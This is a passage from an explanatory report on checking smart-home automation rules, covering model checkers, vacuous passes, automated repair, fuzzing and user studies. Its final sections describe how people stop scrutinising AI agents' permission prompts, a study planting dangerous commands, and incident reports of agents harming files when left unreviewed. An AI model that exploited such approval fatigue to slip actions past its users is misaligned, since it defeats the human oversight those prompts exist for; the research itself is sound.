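This simplification saves a lot of time but can hide faults, as an example from Katoen's lecture shows. Three small programs share a number *x*. One adds 1 if *x* is below 200, another subtracts 1 if *x* is above 0, and the third sets *x* to 0 when it reaches 200. *x* can fall below 0, even though these rules seem to keep it between 0 and 200. If the subtracting program checks *x* when it is 200, and the resetting program sets it to 0 before the subtraction happens, *x* becomes −1. A checker that treats each program's test and action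 as a single step would miss this.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their simplified model with one that allowed events to overlap. On several small systems, both found the same violations. With two apps and seven devices, the overlapping version took 139 minutes to check sequences of three outside events and had not finished four after a week. The simplified version checked seven in about 16 seconds. Longer sequences remained costly, however. For five related apps and ten devices, these were the times on a laptop:

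| Maximum number of outside events | Time to check |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7 seconds |
| 8 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 5.9 hours |
| 11 | 23.4 hours |

### What Soteria found in published apps

Both tools worked on SmartThings apps, which were then small programs written in the Groovy language. Soteria derives a transition system from an app's code and passes it to a standard model checker. Celik and colleagues tested 65 apps they had collected in late 2017, 35 from Samsung's official collection and 30 from the user forum. They checked the apps against 35 properties. Five applied to any app, including the rule that an app must never send a device opposite commands in response to the same event. The other 30 concerned particular devices.

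Soteria found ten violations in nine apps, all from the forum. One app unlocked the door at sunrise and locked it at sunset, whether or not anyone was home. Another turned on music while the user was asleep. The researchers checked each report by hand and found no false alarms. They think the official apps did better because Samsung's reviewers spent a couple of months examining each one.

The researchers then tested 28 groups of apps that a user might install together. Three groups, with 17 apps in total, had eleven more violations, and this time official apps were involved. In one group, two official apps responded to the same door or window sensor, one by switching a device on and the other by switching it off. Reviewing each app separately would not have caught this conflict.

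Celik and colleagues illustrate how such a chain can become dangerous:

1. A smoke detector senses smoke, and the alarm app turns on a light.
2. Another app sees the light come on and changes the house from "away" to "home".
3. A heating app responds to the new setting by locking the front door.

The counterexample ends with smoke in the house and a locked door.

The properties being checked can also conflict with each other. Suppose one app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers during a fire, and another closes the valve when it detects a leak. Water from the sprinklers sets off the leak detector, and the second app cuts off the supply. A resident might reasonably ask for the valve to be open whenever there is a fire and closed whenever there is a leak. No rules can satisfy both properties when the sprinklers have wet the floor, so the leak property needs an exception for fires.

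The researchers also asked on the SmartThings forum whether the violations in single apps were real bugs, and received eight answers. Soteria had flagged an app that sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected no water. One user did this deliberately, to find out when his Christmas tree needed watering. Another pointed out that lights switching on and off in an empty house could make burglars think someone was home. The apps did break the properties Soteria checked, but those properties did not match what these users wanted.

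### What IoTSan found

Nguyen and colleagues checked 150 SmartThings apps against 45 properties. They also examined how people set the apps up, because the same app can be safe or unsafe depending on which devices it controls. They found 147 violations of 20 properties.

The researchers first divided the apps into six groups of 25 and chose sensible settings themselves. They found 38 violations, and 12 more when they allowed devices or their connections to fail. In one case, a motion sensor failed, so the app that should have locked the door when everyone left never started. None of the apps checked whether a device had carried out a command.

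The other 97 violations came from configurations by seven student volunteers, who each set up ten groups of about five apps. One app's description said it controlled a heater "or" an air conditioner, but five of the seven students thought it controlled both and selected both power outlets. In hot weather, the app would have turned on the heater and the air conditioner together.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how often violations occur in real homes, because the researchers grouped the apps in the first experiment at random and the students' violations partly repeat the same misunderstanding. Of the 135 violations without device failures, 22 were repeated commands, which are often harmless. Still, the students' results are good evidence that a checker needs to know which devices the resident has connected to an app, as well as the app's code.

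The most complicated violation involved four apps. When the lights went off at night, an app called Good Night changed the house's mode, and another called Unlock Door responded to the change by unlocking the main door while people slept. The remaining two apps controlled the lights. Nguyen and colleagues also print the counterexample for a simpler version, in which a woman called Alice has only a presence sensor, a lock and two apps:

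1. Alice leaves home, and the sensor reports that she is not present.
2. Auto Mode Change sets the house to "away".
3. Unlock Door receives the news that the mode has changed.
4. Unlock Door unlocks the door while nobody is home.

The description of Unlock Door suggested that it acted only when the user asked it to, but its code also responded to every change of mode. Alice could see from the counterexample which app to remove, whereas a warning that her apps might conflict would have left her to work out why.

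### What a pass proves

A full search that finds no counterexample proves that the model, with the rules it was given, satisfies the property being checked. For the window, this means that if the home starts in one of the chosen states and follows the two rules, no sequence of events in the model leaves the window open in the rain. A change to the model, the rules or the property requires a new check.

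Katoen warns that model checking is "only as 'good' as the system model". The proof for the window assumes that the rain sensor works and that the motor carries out every command. It doesn't cover a skylight left out of the model, or what happens while the window is closing.

The proof also applies only to the rules the checker received. If the resident later adds a rule, or the window manufacturer's app opens the window every morning, the result no longer describes the home. The checker can run again when somebody adds a rule, but it cannot account for a rule stored in an app it cannot access.

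A proof also doesn't show that the property expresses what the resident meant. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from conformance, which is whether a system satisfies the formal statement. A program can decide conformance, but only a person can make the final judgment on fidelity. In Shashank's study of four computer-chip designs, language models translated written requirements into formal properties, and only 44 of the 98 translations matched the intended meaning. Anyone who trusted successful proofs of these properties would have accepted as satisfied 56 (23%) of the 244 requirements that the designs violated, even though the proofs themselves were correct.

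Some tools also stop before they have searched the whole model. IoTSan examines sequences only up to a chosen number of outside events, so a search limited to ten will miss a fault that needs twelve. To save memory, it stores a short code for each visited state instead of the full state. If two states have the same code, the tool may skip one of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use it to find faults, and a search that finds none is weaker evidence that the rules are free of faults than a complete search that finds none.

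### Vacuous passes

A property can also pass because the situation it describes never arises in the model, which engineers call a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. If the system never receives a request, it satisfies the property automatically.

This could easily happen with the window. Suppose the resident replaces a broken rain sensor, and the new one gets a new identifier. The property still refers to the old sensor, which now always reads as dry in the model. G(raining → closed) passes whatever the rules do, because "raining" is never true. The report would look the same as one for a home with two working rules.

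To detect a vacuous pass, a checker can replace part of the formula and see whether the result changes. If it replaces "closed" with "false", the property becomes G(not raining), meaning it never rains. This should fail with a counterexample that shows rain beginning. If it passes, the original result did not depend on the window.

Replacing "raining" with "true" gives G(closed), which means the window is always closed. This property should fail too, with a counterexample in which the window is open on a dry day. If it passes, the rules may be too restrictive. For example, a rule that closes the window whenever anyone opens it would satisfy the rain property without being accommodating, and this test would detect it.

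These tests take little computing time. According to *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, the time needed grows no faster than the time for an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checking has become a standard step in commercial model checkers. Soteria avoids one crude version of the problem by testing a property on an app only if the app uses all the devices the property mentions.

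The problem matters more now that language models write properties. In Shashank's study, one model had to describe a queue in a computer chip. Under the instructions, the sender was not supposed to add anything while the queue was full, and the model turned this into an assumption that the sender never would. A vacuity check proved two of the model's properties vacuous. The instruction was reasonable advice to the sender, but assuming that the sender followed it meant the check skipped a situation where a faulty chip could go wrong.

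A model can pass both tests for the rain property and still leave out something important. Suppose its author assumed that only an app could open the window, and that the app did so only on dry days. The model would include both rain and an open window, so neither test would detect the omission. The obvious rule on its own would then pass, because nobody in the model opens the window by hand during a storm.

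## Delays, physical effects and human behaviour

In the model with the rain sensor, the window closes in a single step and nothing else in the house changes. In a real home, a heater may need an hour to warm a room, a rule may postpone its action by ten minutes, several devices share the same air and light, and people open windows by hand. A rule can pass a check against a model that omits these facts and still fail in the house.

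Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TAPFixer*, present a program that finds and repairs faults of this kind. One of their test cases concerns an electric blanket:

- IF the user comes home THEN turn on the blanket ten minutes later.
- IF the user leaves THEN turn off the blanket.

Suppose she comes home at 6:00 to fetch something and leaves at 6:06. The second rule sends an "off" command to a blanket that is already off. At 6:10 the postponed command turns the blanket on in an empty home, and it stays on until the next time she leaves. In a model that carries out every action immediately, the blanket would go on at 6:00 and off at 6:06, so the rules would pass.

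### Three sources of delay

TAPFixer separates quantities that change at once, such as the position of a switch, from those that change slowly, such as temperature. Yu and colleagues call them immediate and tardy attributes. The program then adds three kinds of delay to the model:

- A rule can contain its own delay, as the blanket rule does. TAPFixer gives it a timer, so "turn on the fan for five minutes" starts a countdown from 300 seconds.
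- A slow quantity takes time to reach a given value, for example when a heater has to bring the room to 20 °C.
- A sensor reports only at intervals. Yu and colleagues observed gaps from a few seconds for presence sensors to a dozen minutes for temperature sensors.

Because of the reporting gap, TAPFixer keeps two values for the same quantity, the real one and the last one the platform received. If a room passes 24 °C at 2:01 and the sensor next reports at 2:12, a rule that triggers at 24 °C fires eleven minutes late, after anything else that happens in between.

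### The fan that stops too early

Yu and colleagues' main example of a timing fault has two rules for one ventilating fan:

- Air quality: IF carbon dioxide rises above 1,000 parts per million THEN turn on the fan for 15 minutes.
- Arrival: IF the user comes home THEN turn on the fan for 5 minutes.

One evening the rules run as follows:

1. At 6:00 the user comes home, and the arrival rule starts the fan.
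2. At 6:03 carbon dioxide passes 1,000 parts per million. The air-quality rule fires, and the fan should now run until 6:18.
3. At 6:05 the arrival rule's timer ends and turns off the fan.

The room gets two minutes of extra ventilation instead of fifteen, and the air-quality rule will not fire again while the carbon dioxide level stays high. The ventilation is also cut short if carbon dioxide passes the threshold first and the user comes home less than ten minutes later, because the arrival rule's timer still ends before the air-quality rule has finished.

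A comparison of the two rules' actions would probably miss this, or at most report a duplication, because both rules turn the fan on. The problem comes from the "off" command implied by "for 5 minutes".

The fault occurs only if the carbon dioxide level crosses the threshold between ten minutes before the user arrives and five minutes after. If each event happened once a day at an independent, random time, the crossing would fall in that window on about one day in 96, and a month's trial would have a 27% chance of including such a day.

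Yu and colleagues criticise two obvious repairs that a tool can make: changing the length of a delay, and turning the fan back on after the interruption. With either repair, one rule can still interrupt the other. A better repair would change what happens when the arrival timer ends, so that the fan stops only if the air-quality rule no longer requires it to run.

### Devices that share the same air

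Rules can also meet through a physical channel, as when the robot vacuum set off the motion sensor. In that case it was enough to know that the connection existed. With temperature, the outcome often depends on how strong each effect is. Take three rules from Yu and colleagues:

- IF the temperature falls below 16 °C THEN turn on the heater.
- IF the temperature rises above 20 °C THEN open the window.
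- IF the temperature rises above 24 °C THEN turn off the heater.

The heater warms the room to 20 °C and the window opens. On a mild day, the room may still reach 24 °C, and the heater turns off. On a cold day, the draught keeps the room below 24 °C, so the heater stays on, possibly after everyone has left the house.

TAPFixer adds up the effects of all running devices. Suppose a heater adds between 2 and 4 °C an hour, and an open window removes between 1 and 4 °C. With the middle value of each range, the room gains half a degree an hour and reaches 24 °C after eight hours, so a check using only those values would show that the heater eventually turns off. With the full ranges, the room could lose up to 2 °C or gain up to 3 °C an hour, and the checker can find the case of a cold day when the room never reaches 24 °C and the heater never turns off.

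Yu and colleagues represent the effects of devices as ranges. They measured these effects in a few fixed home environments, combined the results with published figures, and covered nine channels, including temperature, light, humidity, smoke and sound. A wide range makes it less likely that the model misses the conditions in a real home, but it also includes combinations that may never occur there, such as the weakest heater with the coldest draught. The model also simplifies by adding the effects together, since an open window removes more heat when the room is warmer.

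Some changes come from outside the rules, such as when somebody fries onions or opens a window by hand. TAPFixer represents such interference as nondeterministic, meaning that a reading can take any value and the checker has to check them all, so nobody has to predict who will open the window or when.

A simpler method records only which channels each device affects. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services*, used it on 60 official SmartThings apps and found 99 possible physical interactions. For instance, a rule that turns on a humidifier might start a dehumidifier. But the method compares only channel names and, like iRuler with the IFTTT rules, ignores thresholds, so many of the 99 may be impossible in practice.

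Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 name the channel for each app from a short description. It was right for 83% of the apps, or 93% when the answer key left out the effects of doors and windows. It did well on a device's main effect but poorly on side effects, such as the noise of an air conditioner or the way it dries the air. Newer models would probably identify more of these side effects, but they still could not predict from a description how fast a particular bedroom cools.

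### Repair by checking the opposite

Once TAPFixer has found a violation, it uses the model checker a second time to look for a repair. Take the property that the heater is off whenever nobody is home. With *h* for "somebody is home" and *o* for "the heater is on", it is:

G(¬*h* → ¬*o*)

With the three temperature rules, the checker finds a counterexample in which the house is empty and the heater is running. TAPFixer then reverses the part after the arrow:

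G(¬*h* → *o*)

This formula requires the heater to be on whenever the house is empty, which nobody wants. TAPFixer uses the checker to find a counterexample, because a sequence of events that leads to an empty house with the heater off describes good behaviour.

The faulty rules may offer no useful route to that behaviour, though. None of the three turns off the heater when the user leaves. TAPFixer therefore loosens the model so that it allows more than the present rules do, including changes of state that no rule causes yet. It then works through these steps:

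1. The checker searches the loosened model for a counterexample to the reversed property.
2. TAPFixer turns the route it finds into a possible change to the rules.
3. It tests whether the change keeps the home out of the original bad state.
4. If the change fails, TAPFixer tightens the model to exclude that route and searches again.

The search produces two changes for the heater. It adds a new rule, IF the user leaves THEN turn off the heater, and it adds the condition WHILE the user is home to the rule that turns on the heater below 16 °C. Both are necessary. Without the condition, the heating rule could switch the heater back on an hour after the user left.

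AutoTap finds the events that lead into a forbidden state and blocks each one, whereas TAPFixer searches for a route to a permitted state and adds it to the rules. A repair can change a rule's structure, by adding a trigger or condition, or only its numbers. Neither program can check whether the property itself is sensible. This property, for example, keeps that heater off while the family is away, even in a hard frost.

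Properties can also conflict, as the ones about fires and leaks did. TAPFixer resolves these conflicts using a ranking of the properties, so someone has to decide beforehand whether, for example, opening the window to let out carbon monoxide matters more than keeping it closed in the rain.

### How many violations TAPFixer repaired

Yu and colleagues collected 1,177 rules from SmartThings apps and IFTTT. From these they drew 110 random groups of 15 to 30 rules, each with a mix of sensors and devices, and checked every group against 53 properties. They found 5,244 violations. Their tool, TAPFixer, repaired 4,544 of them (86.65%), based on the researchers' manual inspection of the violations and repairs. The repair rate ranged from 70% to over 99% across property categories. In a second test, which grouped the properties by the device they concern and gave some priority over others, TAPFixer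 repaired 83.60% of violations.

Nine in ten of the 5,830 checks (110 groups against 53 properties) failed, which is surprisingly high. Real homes probably do better, because their owners choose rules that belong together. A home can also violate a property because it lacks a rule. Two of Yu and colleagues' smaller test cases have a violation but no rules. Some of the 4,544 repairs may therefore have added a missing rule rather than resolved a conflict between existing ones.

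In a study closer to ordinary use, 23 participants wrote 394 rules for a home with a fixed layout. The researchers analysed a sample of 55 faults in these rules, and TAPFixer repaired 52 of them. The largest group, with 23 faults, involved rules that triggered one another through a physical channel, usually temperature. The participants tended to write one rule to switch a heater on and another to switch it off, which left a gap where a window or an air conditioner could interfere. A checker that didn't model physical effects would have been unlikely to find these faults.

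Yu and colleagues also compared TAPFixer with three earlier repair tools on seven cases. Five had faults involving delays or physical effects, including the heater, the blanket and an extended version of the fan, and the other two had no rules. TAPFixer repaired all seven. AutoTap fully repaired three and partly repaired the heater case. Of the other two tools, one partly repaired the heater case and the other repaired nothing. For the fan, AutoTap added a rule that turned it back on after each interruption.

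This comparison favours TAPFixer, since its developers built the cases around the features they had added. A larger comparison used 25 groups of rules and only the properties that both TAPFixer and AutoTap could express. AutoTap failed to repair 55% of the violations and TAPFixer 21%. AutoTap did much better in its own tests because the tasks fitted its list of devices. In the larger comparison, it could model only about 54% of the material, and nearly half of its failures came from what it could not model. The rest came from the way it repairs rules.

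### Why some repairs failed

Across the two tests on published rules, TAPFixer left 1,575 violations unrepaired. Yu and colleagues examined these and give three main causes.

Sometimes the SMT solver inside the model checker set the value of a statement unrelated to the fault, which led the search towards a useless change. Rerunning the program can help, as can loosening one rule at a time instead of the whole set.

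Other failures occurred because TAPFixer can generate only certain kinds of rule. It can use a numerical reading as a new rule's trigger but not as its condition. For example, it could write IF the temperature rises above 24 °C THEN turn off the heater, but not IF the user leaves WHILE the temperature is above 24 °C THEN turn off the heater, so it can't repair a fault that needs the second form.

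The remaining cases had too many statements to track. TAPFixer limits how many it tracks to avoid state explosion, and stops when it reaches the limit. A higher limit would allow more repairs but take longer.

A successful repair also depends on accurate measurements. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their measured effects "is hard to guarantee as the home environment changes". They expect such changes to be infrequent once the devices are in place, and suggest a program that would regularly update the figures from sensor data. But new curtains or a closed door can change how fast a room warms even if the devices stay the same, and a repair that relied on the old range may then stop working.

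### Testing instead of searching everything

Each delay and range adds to the number of states, so an exhaustive search of a realistic model takes a lot of computation. A fuzzer runs the system on many varied inputs and watches for failures, without trying to cover every state. *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) describes a fuzzer for C and C++ programs that looks for violations of a property written in LTL. It starts from the observation that engineers mostly use software model checking to find bugs, even though the technique can also prove their absence.

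Blind fuzzing would find the fan's fault slowly. With the two times chosen at random, only about one simulated day in 96 would bring them close enough together to trigger it. A guided fuzzer can measure how near each test came to a violation and vary the tests that came nearest.

Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, use a score that shows how such a measurement can work. One of their properties requires the humidity *H* to stay between 30% and 80% while somebody is home. They calculate three numbers:

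- *P*₁ is 1 if somebody is home and −1 if not.
- *P*₂ = (*H* − 80)/*H*, which is positive when the air is too humid.
- *P*₃ = (30 − *H*)/30, which is positive when the air is too dry.

The overall score is −min(*P*₁, max(*P*₂, *P*₃)), and a negative score means a violation. With somebody home, a humidity of 60% scores 0.33, 76% scores 0.05 and 90% scores −0.11. Both 60% and 76% would get the same pass-or-fail result, but the lower score at 76% makes it the better starting point for the next test. If the house is empty, the property doesn't apply, so the score is 1 even at 90% humidity.

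*Temporal Specification Oriented Fuzzing for Trigger-Action-Programming Smart Home Integrations* (ICSE 2026) presents HAFuzz, a guided fuzzer for smart home rules. It combines a formal model of the rules with a search that adapts as it runs. HAFuzz typically found a violation within 50 milliseconds, faster than conventional model checking. The evaluation covered 3,343 properties in linear temporal logic (LTL). A language model helped produce the test cases by altering ones people had written, so many may resemble one another.

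Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is another way to steer the search. Wan, Dai and Sun propose using it to choose the changes in the environment that are most likely to expose a fault between rules.

### Language models as residents

People are the hardest part of a home to simulate. Yu and colleagues describe one rule that turns on the heater when the user comes home and another that turns off all power at 11 pm if nobody is moving. The rules work together if the user is always home by 11, but if she comes home at midnight, the heater runs while she sleeps.

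Li and colleagues tried using language models to simulate a resident's behaviour. They simulated one room with seven devices, including a heater, a humidifier and a window, and used weather records from 2018 to 2023 for outdoor conditions. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model received the time, the readings and the state of each device, and chose new settings as a resident might. A separate program checked ten properties every minute, including that the window was closed when the house was in "away" mode and that the heater and the air conditioner were not running together.

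Without a simulated resident, the room violated four of the ten properties, mostly in colder months. Adding a resident made violations of all ten more frequent. The properties violated most often included the one about the window and those requiring temperature and humidity to stay within a range.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that human behaviour exposes weaknesses in the rules. That is plausible, since a person who turns off the heater in a cold room creates the same problem as one who opens a window after the rain has started. But the experiment does not separate realistic behaviour from plain error. The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. One sample answer that the researchers gave them to imitate listed the same room at 0 °C in one line and 16 °C in another.

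The larger Vicuna model caused more violations than the smaller one. Li and colleagues attribute this to its more complex behaviour, but it may equally have made more mistakes. Comparing the models with a program that pressed buttons at random would help to decide between these explanations, and comparing them with real residents would help more. The measure, the share of checks that failed, is also hard to interpret. One cold hour counts as 60 violations, and a resident who opens the window for fresh air can break a property even when no rule is wrong.

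Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Simulating the Resident*, use a newer model, GPT-5.4, and make each simulated resident behave consistently. The model first writes a short profile of the person's working hours and habits. It then writes a story of the morning, with an exact time for each use of a device, and converts the story into commands that a laboratory with real devices could run. In the one example they report, an office worker turns up the heating when he gets up and uses his devices in a burst before leaving at 8:30, while his partner, who works from home, uses hers throughout the morning.

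This looks more like a household, but an orderly one, because the instructions require the model to state whether each device stays on or goes off whenever someone leaves a room or finishes a task. Jüttner and Buchmann say they have not yet established whether such residents can be as irregular, inconsistent and forgetful as real ones. That behaviour matters most for testing rules, because a test with a simulated couple who always come home by 11 would never reveal that a rule can leave the heater running all night.

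### What each method finds and what it costs

TAPFixer took between 94 and 267 seconds to check and repair the faults in cases with 21 rules. HAFuzz's 50 milliseconds is far shorter, but HAFuzz only finds violations, while TAPFixer also has to work out what to change. A household can wait a few minutes for a check on rules that may run for years, so it has little reason to prefer the fuzzer for speed alone. The difference matters more to a platform that checks millions of homes or warns users while they are still editing a rule.

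Exhaustive methods can also become much faster. *Knox* (2026) compares a checker of that name with an older one, TapChecker, which looks only for conflicts between pairs of routines. For a living room, TapChecker took 0.66 seconds with 50 routines and 69 seconds with 500, growing about a hundredfold, as did the number of pairs. Knox took 0.03 and 0.24 seconds, and it can also find conflicts that need three routines at once. In a separate test with only seven devices and five routines, trying every combination was too slow to be practical. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the size of the home, although these times don't show how long either program would need for slow heating or postponed actions.

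Simulating residents takes more computation. Simulating six years of weather, with a request to the AI model every half hour, takes as many as 105,000 requests for each model tested, yet covers only one course of events. If a condition arises once in five years on average, a six-year run has a 30% chance of missing it, and any mistake the simulated resident doesn't make goes untested. A fuzzer that finds no violation may also have missed one, whereas a completed search of a model rules out every violation within that model.

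If the model lets a person do anything at any moment, an exhaustive search will report faults that depend on unrealistic behaviour, for example opening and closing a window ten times in a minute. A simulated resident could help to sort these reports by showing which faults arise during a believable day.

Tests can also expose errors in the model. Seo and colleagues' simulator gives the same result each time it runs the same events, so an engineer could replay a counterexample in a similar simulator with different heaters or rooms. Yu and colleagues ran their repaired test cases on Home Assistant. In such a test of the fan, the user would arrive at 6:00, the carbon dioxide reading would rise at 6:03, and the engineer would check whether the fan stops at 6:05. If it keeps running until 6:18, the platform handles overlapping timers differently from the model, and the engineer should correct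 the model before changing any rules.

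## What the person approving a rule can judge

A checker can test whether rules satisfy a property, but a person has to judge whether the rules and the property are what the household wants. To help her, a platform can show her the rules, a property they satisfy, or examples of what the home will do. Experiments suggest that the best choice depends on the case. People cope fairly well with one or two short rules. When a wish takes several rules to carry out, they do better with clearly worded properties. When they have to choose between long, similar sets of rules, it helps to see the situations in which the sets behave differently.

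### What people want from a home

To decide which properties AutoTap should support, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to imagine a house with 27 such devices. Each person wrote ten statements that should hold at all times, with few exceptions. Half of them saw four sample statements first. Nearly all the answers fitted seven templates:

| Type of property | Example from a participant | Share, no samples seen | Share, samples seen |
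|---|---|---|---|
| A state that always or never holds | The refrigerator is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| An event that never happens | The thermostat never goes above 75 degrees | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state with a time limit | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds each time | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| States that go together or exclude each other | The washing machine and the dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
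| A state that depends on another state | The stove is off if no one is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| An event that depends on a state | The window never opens while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event that depends on another event | The door locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

The first two types have no condition. They made up 65% of the statements from people who saw no samples and 29% of those from people who did. People seem to express more detailed wishes when they see samples, though the samples may also influence what they ask for.

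People also leave out wishes that seem obvious to them. In the 2023 survey of 447 people by McCall and colleagues, 92% rated safety at home as an important goal. But when 174 of them described what their automations were for, or would be for, 69% mentioned comfort and convenience and fewer than 6% mentioned safety. McCall and colleagues conclude that people want safety as an implicit property of the home. If so, a platform that checks only what the resident asks for will rarely check whether the heater can run all night in an empty house.

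### Writing rules and writing properties

In AutoTap's second study, 78 people each did 7 tasks from a set of 14. Some wrote rules, and others filled in property templates from menus. The property group had a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for five. Most of those five tasks needed several rules. When one rule was enough, for example to stop a room from getting too hot, the two groups often did about equally well.

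One of the five concerned a robot vacuum that gets stuck on the curtains' drawstring, which lies on the floor when the curtains are open. A correct solution needs two rules, such as:

- IF the vacuum starts WHILE the curtains are open THEN close the curtains.
- IF the curtains open WHILE the vacuum is running THEN turn off the vacuum.

Fewer than 5% of the people who wrote rules included both. More than 55% of the property group solved the task, which only required them to state that the vacuum should never be on while the curtains are open.

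However, several people in the property group wrote that the open curtains and the running vacuum "should always occur together". With *o* for "the curtains are open" and *v* for "the vacuum is running", they needed G¬(*o* ∧ *v*), but this wording means G(*o* ↔ *v*), where ↔ stands for "exactly when". The two properties agree on only one of the four possible states:

| Curtains | Vacuum | What the user wants | "Always occur together" |
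|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Running | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Open | Off | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Closed | Running | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Closed | Off | Allowed | Allowed |

Rules that satisfy the mistaken property start the vacuum whenever somebody opens the curtains, so the vacuum runs into the drawstring. A model checker would correctly report that these rules satisfy the property.

The comparison somewhat favours properties, because Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on the wishes from their first study. Even with properties, every participant missed some of the cases in one task, which needed two properties or six rules. Participants rated the property menus 63 out of 100 for usability and the rule editor 70, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

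### How wording changes the result

McCall and colleagues asked people to express a goal by filling in a template. When the goal was to keep the windows closed in the rain, 98% succeeded with "I [always/never] want ___", but only 37% did with "___ and ___ should [always/never] occur together". Everyone who chose "always" in the second template failed, while 89% of those who chose "never" succeeded. The researchers think people read the "always" form as "if the first, then the second", but it also requires the reverse.

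Across all the templates, 74% of answers were correct for the windows, 51% for keeping a dryer off until 5 pm and 28% for keeping a room below 73 °F at night. Nobody got the room temperature goal right with the template "Whenever ___ make sure that ___". Yet when people chose the most natural of several completed sentences, "whenever" came first or second in every scenario where it appeared. A platform therefore shouldn't pick its wording by asking users which sentence they prefer.

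People who had used automations or worked with computers did about as well on most tasks as people who had not.

A language model could fill in the template, so the person would only have to read the result. These studies mostly tested writing, though. Someone who can't write a property correctly may still notice when a finished one is wrong, or may accept "always occur together" because it sounds about right.

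### Warnings about patterns

Many tools warn about a pattern in the rules, such as a loop or a chain, without any information about what the resident wants. McCall and colleagues explained such patterns to 273 people and asked them to pick which of four sets of rules contained a given pattern, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the pattern was two rules that do the same thing in response to different events, 83% chose correctly. When it was a chain, only 37% did, although 58% had called chains easy to understand.

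People often did not mind the patterns. For every pattern, at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" like to have it in their home. Even when rules could send opposite commands at the same moment, only 41% always wanted to avoid them. Like the telephone customers in Zave's examples, some of these people probably had good uses for an interaction. Others may not have understood what they were accepting, and the survey results can't distinguish the two groups. Still, depending on the pattern, 66% to 89% said they would use a tool to find it.

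A resident who is warned that two rules "form a chain" has to work out the consequences herself. She can much more easily judge the warning "when you come home, the security camera will turn off", because it describes what will happen in her home.

### Reviewing a repair that a program wrote

Some of the people behind AutoTap later examined what happens when a program proposes changes and a person chooses among them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched 30 people spend a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a simulated three-dimensional house. Each person did five tasks, with one of three kinds of help:

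- Ten people edited the rules by hand.
- Ten marked events in the home's history that should or should not have happened. A program then proposed changes.
- Ten got proposals from a program that guessed what was wrong from their own actions, such as closing a blind that a rule had just opened.

Of the ten people who worked by hand, at most two found a completely correct repair on each of four tasks. Five did on the easiest task, which only required changing the time in one rule. People who marked the history did significantly better on three of the five tasks, but they took about 11 minutes per task instead of 5.

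The program that guessed from people's actions gave a significant improvement on only one task. It relied on people reacting immediately, but in two tasks they learned of the fault only long afterwards. In one of these, a door stood open all night and the resident noticed it in the morning, and the program did not propose a correct repair in any of the ten sessions. This is a serious weakness for standing rules, because many of their failures happen while everybody is asleep or out.

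Choosing a repair was still easier than writing one. In 21 of the 50 sessions without a program's help, people misunderstood the parts of a rule, for instance by treating "while" as another trigger, and all 21 sessions failed. People with proposed repairs were confused in the same way in 43 sessions but found a completely correct repair in 26 of them.

But reviewing proposals led to other errors. People misread a statement, for example taking "outside" for "office", in 28 of 50 sessions in one group with proposals and 18 of 50 in the other, compared with one session among those who edited by hand. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people read less accurately when they did not write the text themselves. In 10 of the 100 sessions with proposals, the participant rejected every correct repair. One woman rejected a repair that would have kept a blind closed because she thought an extra condition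 made a rule fire more often.

The program could also show how the home would have behaved in the past with each repair in place. The researchers introduced this display beforehand, but people used it to decide in only 9 of the 100 sessions. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only ten people, but putting a helpful display behind a button doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

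### How closely people read requests

The participants in these studies knew their job was to find faults. In ordinary use, people have other things to do. The best recent evidence on how they behave comes from their use of AI agents that ask permission before acting.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so actual attention is probably lower. Respondents do report varying their attention sensibly, with 77% saying they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

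Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

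Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But a real user who sees dozens of prompts a day would have the same reason to get tired of them.

A household approves rules far less often than that. In this respect, a rule is more like the plans Claude Code presents before a large task, and users reject 39% of those. People apparently push back when a request is rare and covers a whole course of action. They may not be rejecting the right plans, though, since someone can reject one plan over taste and miss a danger in the next.

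Some requests don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, people had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. "Set the house to away" has the same problem if the person doesn't know that "away" also turns on the alarm.

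Standing permissions can also be broader than they look. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

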